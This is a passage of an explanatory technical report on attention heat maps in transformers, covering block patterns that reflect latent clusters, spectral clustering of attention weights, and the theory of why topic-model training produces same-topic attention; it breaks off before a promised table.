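# Attention heat maps as evidence of clusters in data, and the limits of attention as an explanation

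## What an attention heat map shows

An attention heat map shows the weights that a transformer, a type of neural network, computes while it processes an input. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. The map has one row and one column for every piece of the input. The shade of each cell represents a weight between 0 and 1, which is the share that one piece has in a weighted average used to update another. On many inputs the bright cells form squares, and these squares often match groups in the data, such as words on the same subject. Researchers have used the maps to find such groups and to explain why a model gave a particular output.

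### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from *Transformers*, a chapter of MIT course notes, "talked" may become "talk" and "ed". The model then gives each token an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. It also adds information about each token's position, because attention alone doesn't account for word order.

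The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms every token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum of the original embedding and every layer's contribution so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream.

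The attention step resembles a database lookup that allows inexact matches. The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values*, from Dive into Deep Learning, starts from a database in which key 2 has the value 10 and key 5 has the value 20. In an exact lookup, a query of 5 returns 20, while a query of 4 matches no key. A soft lookup scores every key by its closeness to the query. If the score is the negative squared distance, a query of 4 scores −4 against key 2 and −1 against key 5. These scores become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the lookup returns the weighted average of the values, about 19.5.

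In a transformer the queries, keys and values are vectors, and the model computes all of them from the tokens with three learned matrices. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token, then averages the value vectors accordingly. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the formula for the whole operation:

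A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

output = AV

The rows of Q, K and V are the query, key and value vectors, one row per token, and d is the number of components in each query or key. The matrix QKᵀ/√d holds the attention scores: its entry s_ij is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √d. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The heat map is a picture of the matrix A. The weights in each row of A are positive and sum to one, so row i of the output, Σ_j A_ij v_j, is a weighted average of the value vectors.

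Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large as d increases. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that for large d, unscaled scores would push softmax into regions where its gradients, which drive learning, are extremely small.

### Heads, layers and the causal mask

Each layer has several heads, which are attention units with their own query, key and value matrices. One reason for having several is that tokens relate to each other in more than one way, and different heads can represent different relations. In "The brown capybara is sleeping now", an example from *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), "brown" and "capybara" are adjective and noun, while "capybara" and "is" are subject and verb. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer run in parallel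 and that each adds its contribution to the residual stream.

Every head in every layer has its own map. The original transformer's encoder, which processes the source sentence in translation, had six layers of eight heads, so it produced 48 maps for each sentence. A single published map is always either one selected from many or an average of several.

Models that predict the next token need a causal mask, which stops a token from receiving information from later ones. The model sets the scores for all later tokens to −∞ before softmax, so their weights become exactly zero and the map is empty above the diagonal. BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, has no causal mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

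### Reading rows and columns

Each row represents a token being updated, and each column represents a token it attends to. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses this layout, and this report does the same throughout. The weights in a row show how one token divides its attention, and they always add up to one. Columns have no fixed total, so many tokens can place high weight on the same token. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so the map need not be symmetric. For example, "frog" may place more weight on "toad" than "toad" places on "frog".

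Some papers use other conventions. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) applies softmax down the columns, so its map is the transpose of the one described here. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ren and Wilson, 2025) uses "attention scores" for the numbers after softmax, which are called attention weights here.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a row with scores of 12 and 10 gives the same weights as a row with scores of 2 and 0. A bright cell therefore shows only that a token scored higher than the others in its row. The match may still be poor, because the weights in a row must add up to one even when nothing in the input is relevant.

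Heat maps also show shapes other than squares. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted maps by shape and found diagonals, where tokens attend to the few tokens before them, and vertical lines, where many tokens attend to the same one. Some maps had both.

A heat map also covers just one input. To learn whether a head behaves the same way on other inputs, an analyst has to examine them one at a time, as Yeh and colleagues point out, or average the maps over many examples. Averaging brings out stable patterns but can hide a pattern that occurs in only a few cases. The meaning of an axis label can also change between layers. In the first layer, the column marked "frog" represents little more than the word and its position. By a later layer, the vector at that position may also carry information that earlier heads moved there from other tokens.

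### Hidden groups in the data

A data-generating process is the probabilistic procedure, known or assumed, that produced the data. Topic models assume a simple one. Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, defines a topic as a probability distribution over a vocabulary. For example, a genetics topic gives high probability to words about genetics. To produce a document, the procedure first picks the proportion of each topic in the document. Then, for each word, it draws a topic according to those proportions and draws the word from that topic.

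A reader of the document sees the words but not the topics that produced them. Each topic is a latent cluster, meaning a group in the data-generating process that has no label in the data. Topic modelling tries to reverse the procedure by inferring the topics from the words. When Blei fitted a model with 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, the most probable words of some topics were recognisably about genetics, evolution, disease or computers, although the algorithm was given no information about these subjects.

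Real topics overlap. In Blei's results, for example, "information" is among the top words for both genetics and computers. For their mathematical analysis, Li and colleagues assigned every word to exactly one topic. Their procedure picks a few topics for each document, then generates each word by picking one of those topics at random and a random word from it. A map can then have clean edges between topics, because no word belongs to more than one.

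Groups can appear in an attention heat map in two ways. In the work of Li and colleagues, the clusters are in the training distribution. The model is trained on many documents in which words from one topic occur together, and its weights can store that grouping. The grouping of "frog" with "toad", for example, then applies to every document the model processes.

Wang and colleagues studied clusters that exist only among the items of one prompt. They drew new cluster centres for each prompt, scattered between 10 and 50 points around them, and gave the coordinates to language models as text. Because the groups were new, the trained weights could not contain the answer. Training can supply a general way of comparing numbers, which the model applies to whatever points it receives. A square in this second sort of map is therefore evidence about the items in the prompt, while a square in the first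 sort is evidence about the data on which the model trained.

### Four tokens in two clusters

Suppose an input has four tokens, "frog" and "toad" from a topic about animals, and "algebra" and "calculus" from a topic about mathematics. Suppose also that d is 4, that the query and key of each animal word are both (2, 0, 0, 0), and that those of each mathematical word are both (0, 2, 0, 0). The dot product of a query and a key is then 4 within a cluster and 0 across clusters. Dividing by √4 gives attention scores of 2 and 0.

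The row for "frog" then has the scores 2, 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 16.78. Dividing each by the sum gives two weights of about 0.44 and two of about 0.06. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Attending token | frog | toad | algebra | calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frog | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| toad | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| algebra | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
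| calculus | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A heat map of the table shows two bright squares along the diagonal. The table has block structure, meaning that weights within groups differ from weights between groups. The squares are visible because the tokens are sorted by cluster. If the order were "frog", "algebra", "toad", "calculus", the same weights would form a checkerboard, and with hundreds of tokens in arbitrary order, a reader would probably see no pattern.

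The squares stand out more when the scores within a cluster are larger. If the score within a cluster were 0.2 instead of 2, the weights would be about 0.27 and 0.23, and the map would look almost uniform although the grouping is the same. With a score of 20, each token would split nearly all its attention between the two members of its own cluster.

A causal mask also changes the heat map. "Frog" can then attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, and "toad" gives 0.5 to each of the first two tokens. "Algebra" gives 0.79 to itself and about 0.11 to each animal word. Only the last row is unchanged. The clusters are still the same, but each square loses its upper-right corner and the rows are no longer directly comparable.

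### Two claims about the same picture

Someone who sees the two squares may conclude that the map reflects groups in the data. They may also conclude that it explains the output, and that the model produced its answer because "frog" attended to "toad". Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested that self-attention could give "more interpretable models", since many heads appeared to behave in ways related to the syntax and meaning of a sentence.

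In the four-token example, the map can reflect the groups without explaining the head's output. If the value vectors are single numbers, 1 for the animal words and 0 for the mathematical ones, the output is 0.88 for "frog" and "toad" and 0.12 for the other two, so it distinguishes the topics. If all four values are 1 instead, the weights and the two squares in the map stay the same, because A depends only on the queries and keys. But the output is then 1 for every token, and would be with any other weights.

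Elhage and colleagues point out that, in general, which tokens a head moves information from is separate from what information it moves. A heat map shows only the first. A head whose output does carry the topic may still have no effect on the answer if later parts of the model do not use that output. Dive into Deep Learning therefore calls for experiments that intervene in the model before assigning a head a causal role.

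Wang and colleagues found something close to this separation in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In most middle layers, the map of the input points had squares that matched the clusters, but the rows for the cluster labels the model generated did not. After the researchers trained the model further on clustering problems, matching squares appeared in those rows too. Their picture averages over all heads, so it could hide a single head that connects labels to the right points. Still, the squares among the inputs did not establish how the model chose its labels.

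Conversely, a map can help explain an output without showing any groups. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines a small transformer trained on chains of modular arithmetic. In several heads, the row for the answer position has a bright cell at the last input number, which suggests that the model sends this number straight to the answer. The evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that corrupted the number and then restored internal vectors from a correct run. Restoring the vector at the answer position recovered much of the lost accuracy, while restoring those at the intermediate reasoning steps recovered almost none.

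*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

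*Attention is not Explanation*, which began a long dispute in 2019, warned against using attention weights to pick out the words "responsible for" an output and building a story on them. A heat map with squares carries a similar risk, because anyone who knows that frogs and toads are animals will find it convincing. That knowledge is a fair check on whether the map reflects groups in the data, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such human judgement can measure only plausibility.

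## How clusters are extracted from attention weights

People can spot squares in a small heat map by eye but may disagree about faint ones. Wang and colleagues instead converted attention weights into cluster labels, which they could check against the true clusters. Their procedure needs only the weights and the number of clusters, not the points' coordinates.

### From tokens to items

Wang and colleagues prompted the model to sort points into a given number of clusters and output only the labels. After these instructions, the prompt listed the points' coordinates, rounded to two decimal places. They then averaged the attention matrices of one layer's heads and dropped the rows and columns for the instructions.

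A point such as (3.14, −2.07) takes up several tokens, so it has several rows and columns in the map. To get a single number for each pair of points, the researchers averaged over all the token pairs. If point i occupies the tokens from s_i to e_i, the weight it gives to point j is

W_ij = (1 / (n_i n_j)) Σ_p Σ_q A_pq

Here p runs over the tokens of point i and q over those of point j, and n_i = e_i − s_i + 1 is the number of tokens in point i. If both points have two tokens and the four weights between them are 0.10, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, then W_ij is 0.05. Taking the mean rather than the sum stops a point from gaining weight just because its digits split into more tokens.

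The rows of W no longer add up to one, partly because some of each token's attention went to the instructions. If 90% of a point's attention went to the instructions, its row would be very faint. The next step is therefore to divide each row by its sum, so that it shows how the point's attention is distributed among the points alone.

### Correcting for the causal mask

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in this experiment, has a causal mask, so each point can attend only to itself and earlier points. The second point therefore gives the first a high weight whether or not they belong to the same cluster, while the twentieth spreads its weight over twenty points.

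Suppose twenty points form two clusters of ten, with attention scores of 0.2 within a cluster and 0 across clusters, and the first two points belong to different clusters. The second point then gives the first a weight of 0.45. The last point gives 0.055 to each member of its own cluster and 0.045 to each of the others. An unrelated pair at the top of the map therefore has about eight times the weight of a related pair at the bottom.

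Wang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each row by its number of non-zero entries, so that a value of 1 means an equal share in every row. In the example, the second row is multiplied by 2 and the last by 20. The unrelated pair at the top now has a value of 0.90, and the last row has values of 1.10 within the cluster and 0.90 across clusters.

The correction can't add information that the early rows lack. If the first two points belong to the same cluster, the second splits its weight evenly between them, and both corrected entries are 1. The row would be the same if attention didn't depend on cluster membership.

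Finally, the procedure makes the matrix symmetric, usually by averaging it with its transpose. The causal mask leaves one of the two cells for each pair at zero, and averaging puts the same number in both. The result is an affinity matrix, whose entries are read as similarities.

### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering treats the points as a network whose link strengths are the affinities. It uses the eigenvectors of the matrix to look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

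The four-token example of "frog", "toad", "algebra" and "calculus" shows why this works. Without a causal mask, its weights were 0.44 within a topic and 0.06 across topics. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is 1, and its eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), does not distinguish the tokens. The next largest is 0.76, with the eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), whose signs separate the animals from the mathematical terms. If the tokens were ordered "frog", "algebra", "toad", "calculus", the eigenvector would be (1, −1, 1, −1), which gives the same two groups. The method therefore finds clusters that a reader would miss in an unsorted map.

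With more clusters and noisier weights, signs are not enough to separate the clusters, so the algorithm takes as many leading eigenvectors as there are clusters and uses each point's entries in them as its new coordinates. Implementations usually rescale the matrix first so that points with many strong links don't dominate. A simpler method, often k-means, then groups the points by their new coordinates. K-means places a centre for each cluster, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

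### How well the clusters match

Wang and colleagues generated test data by choosing each coordinate of a cluster centre at random between −10 and 10. They drew the points around each centre from a t-distribution, a bell-shaped distribution whose "degrees of freedom" control how often extreme values occur. At 100 degrees of freedom it is almost Gaussian, while at 1 some points land very far from their centre. The researchers made 100 datasets for each combination of two to five clusters, one to four dimensions and seven settings of the degrees of freedom, for a total of 11,200.

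Cluster labels are arbitrary, so before counting errors the researchers matched the predicted clusters to the true ones in whichever way gave the best agreement. With two clusters, accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%. Putting every point in one cluster gives an accuracy equal to the larger cluster's share of the points.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 74% accuracy when prompted for labels, while spectral clustering on the attention weights of its best layer reached 85%. These headline figures match the averages for two clusters at 100 degrees of freedom, in one, two and three dimensions, which are among the easiest cases. Across all seven degrees-of-freedom settings, the averages for two clusters are 70% for the model's answers and 78% for the best layer.

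The "best layer" is the one whose clusters agree most with the true labels. Reporting this layer makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because someone with unlabelled data would not know which of the model's 32 layers to choose. Even if the layers were equally good and differed only by chance, the highest of 32 results would be better than a typical one.

Wang and colleagues also report results for a fixed layer, layer 23 (counting from 0). On the data behind the 85% figure, layer 23 reaches 84%, so the choice of layer hardly matters there. Its average over all the settings is 75%, about midway between the best layer and the model's answers. The gap between the best layer and layer 23 is largest for three-dimensional points at 1 degree of freedom, where the best layer scores 77%, layer 23 scores 68% and the answers score 64%. Most of the apparent advantage over prompting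 there comes from using the true labels to choose the layer. If the researchers picked layer 23 because it did well on these data, its scores are somewhat inflated too.

K-means on the raw coordinates can cluster such points more accurately than the attention weights. For two three-dimensional clusters at 100 degrees of freedom, k-means gets 99% right, compared with 88% for the best layer. At 1 degree of freedom, it falls to 75%, close to the best layer's 77%. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the model's attention weights reflected groups before any training on clustering problems, even though the model often failed to report those groups when asked.

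### When the answers overtake the map

Wang and colleagues trained the model further (fine-tuning) on about 100,000 generated clustering problems with correct labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning, for two clusters at 100 degrees of freedom.

| Dimensions | Stage | Best layer | Layer 23 | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before | 79 | 79 | 77 |
| 1 | After | 79 | 75 | 94 |
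| 2 | Before | 88 | 87 | 75 |
| 2 | After | 96 | 94 | 98 |
| 3 | Before | 88 | 85 | 71 |
| 3 | After | 99 | 97 | 100 |

After fine-tuning, the answers in every row are more accurate than the clusters extracted from attention. In two and three dimensions the difference is small, and the clusters also become more accurate. In one dimension, however, the accuracy of the answers rises from 77% to 94%, while clusters from the best layer stay at 79% and those from layer 23 get worse.

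Overlap between the clusters can't explain this, because the model answers correctly 94% of the time on the same kind of data. The fine-tuned model must be using information that the extracted map lacks. Averaging over heads may have hidden the pattern in a useful head. The procedure also leaves out the rows for the generated labels, where squares appeared after fine-tuning.

Another possibility is that part of the clustering happens outside attention. In *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms*, Clarkson, Horesh and colleagues designed a transformer that exactly carries out Lloyd's algorithm, the standard procedure for k-means. It uses feed-forward layers and residual connections as well as attention, so a heat map would record only part of its computation. The researchers specified this design themselves, so it doesn't show how Llama clusters points, but it does show that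 a transformer can cluster correctly through steps that no single attention map displays.

### Finding an order that shows the blocks

Spectral clustering gives the same groups in any token order, but the groups visible in a heat map depend on that order. Researchers can sort the map by the true labels if they know them. Otherwise, they have to find a suitable order from the weights.

Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, treats this as an optimisation problem. A pattern is a grid of ones and zeros that marks where large values should be, such as two squares along the diagonal. The pattern distance measures how much of the matrix lies outside the marked cells after the best reordering. If M is the pattern and A^π is the attention matrix with its rows and columns in the order π, then

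d_M(A) = min_π Σ (A^π_ij)², summed over the cells where M_ij = 0

This version uses the same order for rows and columns, which suits attention maps because both axes list the same tokens. A distance of zero means some order puts everything inside the pattern.

Trying every order is impossible for all but tiny matrices, and Ermakov proves that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for two equal blocks. The search is therefore approximate. It holds the rows fixed and uses an efficient algorithm to find the exact best order for the columns, then holds the columns fixed and reorders the rows. For attention maps, it then chooses a single order for both rows and columns and swaps pairs of tokens as long as this improves the result.

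In one worked example, Ermakov scrambled a 6×6 matrix whose large values had formed a band along the diagonal. The sum of squares outside the band fell from 90 to 74, 40 and then 8 as the search alternated between columns and rows. Eight was the minimum, because the original matrix had eight entries of 1 just outside the band, and the final order restored that matrix exactly. On larger matrices, the search can stop at an order that no single step improves, even though a better one exists.

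If the weights fill the blocks exactly, even a perfect search can recover the grouping but not the order of tokens within a group, because shuffling the tokens within a block doesn't change the fit. Swapping two blocks of equal size doesn't change it either.

#### Scoring candidate patterns

An analyst usually doesn't know in advance whether to look for blocks or for something else. Ermakov scores each head against nine patterns and gives it the label of the one that fits best. A pattern with more marked cells will capture more of any matrix by chance, so the score adjusts for the share ρ of cells that the pattern marks:

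score = d_M(A) / (‖A‖² (1 − ρ)^{3/2})

‖A‖² is the sum of all the squared weights, and a lower score is better. To check the method, Ermakov built four kinds of artificial head with 128 tokens, added noise, and scrambled 20 examples of each.

| Artificial head | Correct pattern | Correct out of 20 | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens attend to near neighbours | Band | 15 | Blocks, or blocks plus a band (5) |
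| Tokens attend within three topics | Three blocks | 12 | Three blocks plus a band (8) |
| All tokens attend to one token | Arrowhead | 20 | None |
| Tokens attend to themselves | Diagonal | 0 | Band (20) |

The method found the three topics every time, because the alternative label for the topic heads also contains three blocks. But it also gave a block label to a quarter of the heads that attended only to near neighbours. A block label can therefore be wrong even when the true pattern is among the candidates.

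Real heads show the same ambiguity. Ermakov scored every head of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models on 20 passages of 512 tokens from Wikipedia. Between 67% and 80% of the labels were arrowheads, the shape an attention sink produces, and most of the rest were blocks. But most heads with a block label attended to a wide window of nearby tokens. In about three quarters or more of those cases, the original order of the text fitted almost as well as the best order found. A good block score on ordinary text may therefore reflect nearness in the passage rather than a hidden topic. Ermakov describes a label as the best fit among the candidates, not an identification of what generated the matrix.

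Searching over orders also makes it easier to mistake noise for structure, because the search can gather chance high values into the marked cells. Ermakov tested this by fitting random patterns with the same number of marked cells as the true one. When used to remove noise from a matrix, the random patterns helped clearly less than the true ones, but some still helped more than a standard method. For the attention heads, the baseline was five random orders with no search, which is a weak comparison because a search could improve on random orders even in a matrix without structure.

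A better fit to the block pattern doesn't guarantee more accurate communities either. Ermakov found no gain in accuracy from better-fitting orders on artificial networks whose communities were barely detectable.

To save time, Ermakov scored a random quarter of the 512 positions, but the resulting label matched the full map's label in only about 40% of cases. The gaps between the sampled tokens had destroyed the bands and blocks.

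The colour scale also affects how the heat map looks. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* uses a logarithmic scale because a few tokens receive most of the weight in any head. Wang and colleagues also used one for many of their maps. This scale keeps the ranking of the cells but makes faint squares look stronger relative to the rest.

### Heads that attend away from their own cluster

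The extraction procedure treats a high attention weight as a sign of similarity, but a head can violate this assumption and still depend on the clusters.

Zhmoginov, Sandler and Vladymyrov (2022), in *HyperTransformer*, trained a transformer to produce the weights of a small image classifier from a few labelled pictures. In a model with one layer and one head, the attention map showed that when the transformer built the part of the classifier that recognises a given class, it attended to the pictures of every other class and not to those of the class itself. It could instead have attended to the pictures of that class and averaged their embeddings.

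Zhmoginov and colleagues hypothesize that the model averages the other classes and then reverses the sign, which can give the same result. For example, if there are five classes of equal size and the embeddings of all the pictures average to zero, the mean of the other four classes is minus a quarter of the target class's mean. Reversing its sign therefore gives a vector in the same direction as the target class's mean. They add that attention maps alone aren't enough to determine the details of such calculations.

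A person can still see the groups in this kind of map as dark steps on a bright background, but spectral clustering can miss them. If the weights in the four-token example were 0.06 within a topic and 0.44 across topics, the eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1) would have an eigenvalue of −0.76 instead of 0.76. That eigenvalue would be the smallest instead of the second largest, so a method that uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would leave this one out.

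A single model can also contain heads of both kinds. *DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2026) trained a transformer on samples from Gaussian mixtures, which are distributions made of several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to estimate the density at each point and the direction in which it rises fastest. Averaged over its eight heads, attention in the first layer closely followed the distance between points, with near ones receiving the most weight. But only three of the heads attended to points at close and medium range, while four attended to points in particular directions and one to points far away. Clustering on the map of that last head would tend to group points that are far apart, and the average does not show that such a head exists.

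The formula for attention gives another reason for caution. Suppose that a head uses the points themselves as queries and keys, and leave out the division by √d. Ilin and colleagues show, in a more general form, that the weight from x_i to x_j is then proportional to

exp(½‖x_j‖²) × exp(−½‖x_i − x_j‖²)

The first factor is larger for points far from the origin, whichever point is attending, and the second is larger for points close to the attending point. For three points at 1, 2 and 5 on a line, the point at 1 gives about 94% of its weight to the farthest point, at 5, and only 2% to itself. Distance alone determines the weights only if all the key vectors have the same length.

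Some items may therefore receive attention from their whole cluster, or from every item. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a model they had fine-tuned to cluster images. The squares in its heat map roughly matched the true clusters but were uneven, because representative images received more weight than others in the same cluster.

One alternative is to compare the outputs a head produces for different tokens. In the four-token example with reversed weights, "frog" and "toad" barely attend to each other, but their rows are identical, so their outputs are identical too. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to BERT, computing the dot product between the output vectors of every pair of tokens for each head.

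In BERT's last layer, the attention maps mostly showed bright columns at full stops and commas. The dot products between the head's outputs tended to be high for tokens in the same sentence, so the outputs showed a grouping that didn't appear as squares in the attention maps. These outputs depend on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, and long vectors produce large dot products even when their directions differ somewhat. Squares in a matrix of these dot products are therefore evidence about what the head produces, not about which tokens attend to each other.

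## Why training on topics makes same-topic words attend to each other

Spectral clustering can recover groups from attention weights, but it does not explain why training would put them there. Li and colleagues explained this for the simple case of a one-layer transformer trained on documents from a topic model. They proved what the optimal value matrix, attention weights and embeddings look like, and compared these predictions with models trained on artificial documents and on Wikipedia.

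### The data and the model

In the topic model of Li and colleagues, each word belongs to only one topic. There are T topics of v words each, and every document draws equally on τ topics. For their proofs, they assume infinitely long documents, so each word from a document's topics makes up exactly 1/(τv) of the text. If a document has two topics of ten words each, for example, each of the twenty words makes up 5% of it.

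The model trains by masked language modelling, which means predicting hidden tokens from the visible ones. The procedure selects each position with probability p_m, and the model must predict the original word there. A selected word stays unchanged with probability p_c, becomes a random word with probability p_r, and otherwise becomes a special mask token. The experiments on artificial documents use BERT's rates of 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1. Out of 1,000 words, the procedure therefore selects about 150, of which it masks about 120, replaces about 15 with random words and leaves about 15 unchanged.

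The transformer has a single head and no feed-forward network, residual connection or normalisation. It also has no information about position, because word order says nothing about topics in these documents. To study attention on its own, Li and colleagues fix the embeddings as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the word's own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. No two words then start out more similar than any others. The model's prediction for word a at position i is

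Σ_j A_ij W(a, w_j)

where w_j is the word at position j and W is the value matrix. The entry W(a, b) is the amount that an attended occurrence of b adds to the prediction of a.

### Values first, attention later

When Li and colleagues trained all the matrices together from small random values, training had two stages. Over the first 400 steps, the value matrix grew while the key and query matrices stayed close to zero. The attention scores therefore also stayed close to zero, so every token spread its attention almost evenly. Between steps 400 and 1,000, the key and query matrices grew while the value matrix stayed about the same size, although its entries kept changing.

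The gradients explain why the value matrix is learned before the key and query matrices. Each training step changes a matrix in proportion to the gradient of the loss with respect to it. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so the gradient for the key matrix contains the query matrix as a factor, and vice versa. When both matrices are near zero, both gradients are tiny. For instance, if a query and a key are single numbers equal to 0.01, raising the key by 0.1 raises the score by only 0.001. The gradient for the value matrix instead contains the attention weights, which sum to one in every row even when all the scores are zero. The value matrix also starts small, which slows the keys and queries further because moving attention between words then barely changes the output.

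This argument doesn't depend on topics. Chen and Luo (2025, *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*) studied a one-layer transformer that classifies sequences, and expanded its loss in powers of the initial weight size ε. The first term that depends on the weights has order ε³. It contains the value and feed-forward matrices but not the key or query matrices, which therefore hardly change at first. For the second stage of training, they assume that the other matrices have nearly settled before the key and query matrices start to change much.

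On some tasks, the order in which attention and the output weights are trained also determines whether training succeeds. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained a small transformer to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, without telling it which one. They prove that taking one gradient step on attention, starting from uniform attention, and then training only the output weights fails for at least one choice of symbol, however long the output weights are trained. Training succeeds with one step on the output weights, then one on attention, then further training of the output weights. If the output weights are the same for every symbol, shifting attention cannot change the output, so an early attention step does nothing.

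Li and colleagues saw a rough version of the two stages in a four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia, where the keys and queries stayed small for about 100 steps. With common default settings, however, they usually saw no clear separation between the stages. Their theory therefore simplifies ordinary training by first optimizing the value matrix under uniform attention, then freezing that matrix and optimizing the attention weights.

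### The value matrix pools words by topic

Theorem 2 covers the first stage. It assumes squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, and a very small L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Apart from the entries for the mask token, the best value matrix then contains only two numbers, a larger one for pairs of words from the same topic and a smaller one for pairs from different topics. They differ by

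W_same − W_diff = 1 / (v(1 − (1 − p_c)p_m))

With ten topics of ten words each and BERT's masking rates, the entries of the value matrix are about 0.108 for words in the same topic (W_same) and about −0.008 for words in different topics (W_diff). When the words are sorted by topic, ten squares are visible in the value matrix before any appear in the attention weights.

Uniform attention gives the model the frequency of every word in the masked document. Under squared loss, the best prediction for a hidden word is the set of word frequencies in the original document. The value matrix recovers these frequencies by adding up the masked document's frequencies for all the words in a topic and sharing the total equally among them. Dividing by 1 − (1 − p_c)p_m, the proportion of words that masking leaves unchanged (86.5% here), corrects for the missing words.

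The blocks depend on the L2 penalty. In an infinitely long document, "frog" and "toad" are equally frequent, so the model can predict the frequency of "frog" as well from "frog" alone as from both words. Without the penalty, many value matrices reach the same loss, including a diagonal one in which each word predicts only itself. The penalty favours spreading the weight evenly across the topic's words, because splitting one entry of 1.16 into ten entries of 0.116 reduces the sum of squares from about 1.3 to 0.13.

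Li and colleagues found that training only the value matrix, with attention kept uniform, gave a loss only slightly higher than training everything, so the attention blocks that form later improve predictions very little on these documents.

### How much attention stays within a topic

Theorem 3 covers the second stage, with the value matrix frozen in its block form. It assumes that attention has three levels. If a word from a different topic receives weight c, another word from the same topic receives αc, and another occurrence of the same word receives βc. Since all the words in a topic are equally common, the average weight on the word's own topic, relative to c, is

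γ = ((v − 1)/v)α + (1/v)β

The theorem says that the best attention satisfies

λ₁(τ − 1) < γ < λ₂T

where λ₂ also depends only on the masking rates, and

λ₁ = (1 − (1 − p_c)p_m + p_m p_r)(1 + (1 − p_c)p_m) / (2(1 − (1 − p_c)p_m))

At BERT's rates, λ₁ is 0.88 × 1.135 / 1.73, or about 0.58. The lower bound on γ is therefore 0.58 for two topics per document, 1.15 for three and 5.2 for ten. It exceeds 1 for three or more topics, which means words attend more to their own topic than to others. The upper bound is uninformative because λ₂ is about 5,900.

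This asymptotic result assumes that the number of topics T and the number of topics per document τ both grow without limit, with τ growing much more slowly. It also requires squared loss, p_m below one half, p_c equal to p_r, and topics that aren't very small (at least six words at BERT's rates). The threshold of three topics therefore illustrates the formula and is not a guarantee for real documents with three topics. Li and colleagues also computed the loss numerically for finite cases, with 100 topics of 300 words and between 20 and 80 topics per document. The values of α and β with the lowest loss still had lower limits that rose with τ.

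The exact threshold is also less certain than the formula implies, because the proof ends with a smaller constant than the theorem states. The proof's constant is about 0.37 at BERT's rates, which would move the threshold to four topics. This doesn't change the direction of the result, since the main terms of the loss in the proof are smallest when γ is about 6.5τ, well above both bounds.

The proof also shows why training favors same-topic attention. A mask token looks the same whatever word it hides, so the model can't use it to identify the right topic. Therefore, α and β affect predictions only at selected positions where a word is still visible. If "frog" stays in place and the model must predict "frog" there, attending to animal words helps, because the block value matrix turns them into a prediction for every animal word. A random replacement usually comes from a topic absent from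 the document. Attending to that topic's words would mislead the model, but the document contains few of them. In this theory, the blocks in the heat map come from the 10% of selected words that the procedure leaves unchanged, which are only 1.5% of all tokens.

### When same-topic attention shows no topic squares

Li and colleagues point out that the theorem lets α and β vary freely as long as their weighted average γ stays the same, because a value matrix with uniform blocks adds up the attention within each topic. With ten words per topic, γ = 5 when α = β = 5, and also when α = 1 and β = 41. The first choice produces topic squares. With the second, "frog" attends strongly to other occurrences of "frog" but no more to "toad" than to "algebra", so the map groups identical words instead of topics. Both choices give the same loss, an example of the wider problem that different attention weights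 can produce the same output.

With a diagonal value matrix, the squares can even reverse. Each word then predicts only itself, so attending to "toad" doesn't help predict "frog". Li and colleagues prove that the best α is then less than β / ((v − 1)(1 − (1 − p_c)p_m)), or about 13% of β for ten-word topics at BERT's rates. This bound allows faint squares, but in the models they trained with a diagonal value matrix, the squares reversed. The table gives average attention weights for two groups of models trained with the same algorithm and learning rate, on documents of 100 to 150 words from ten topics.

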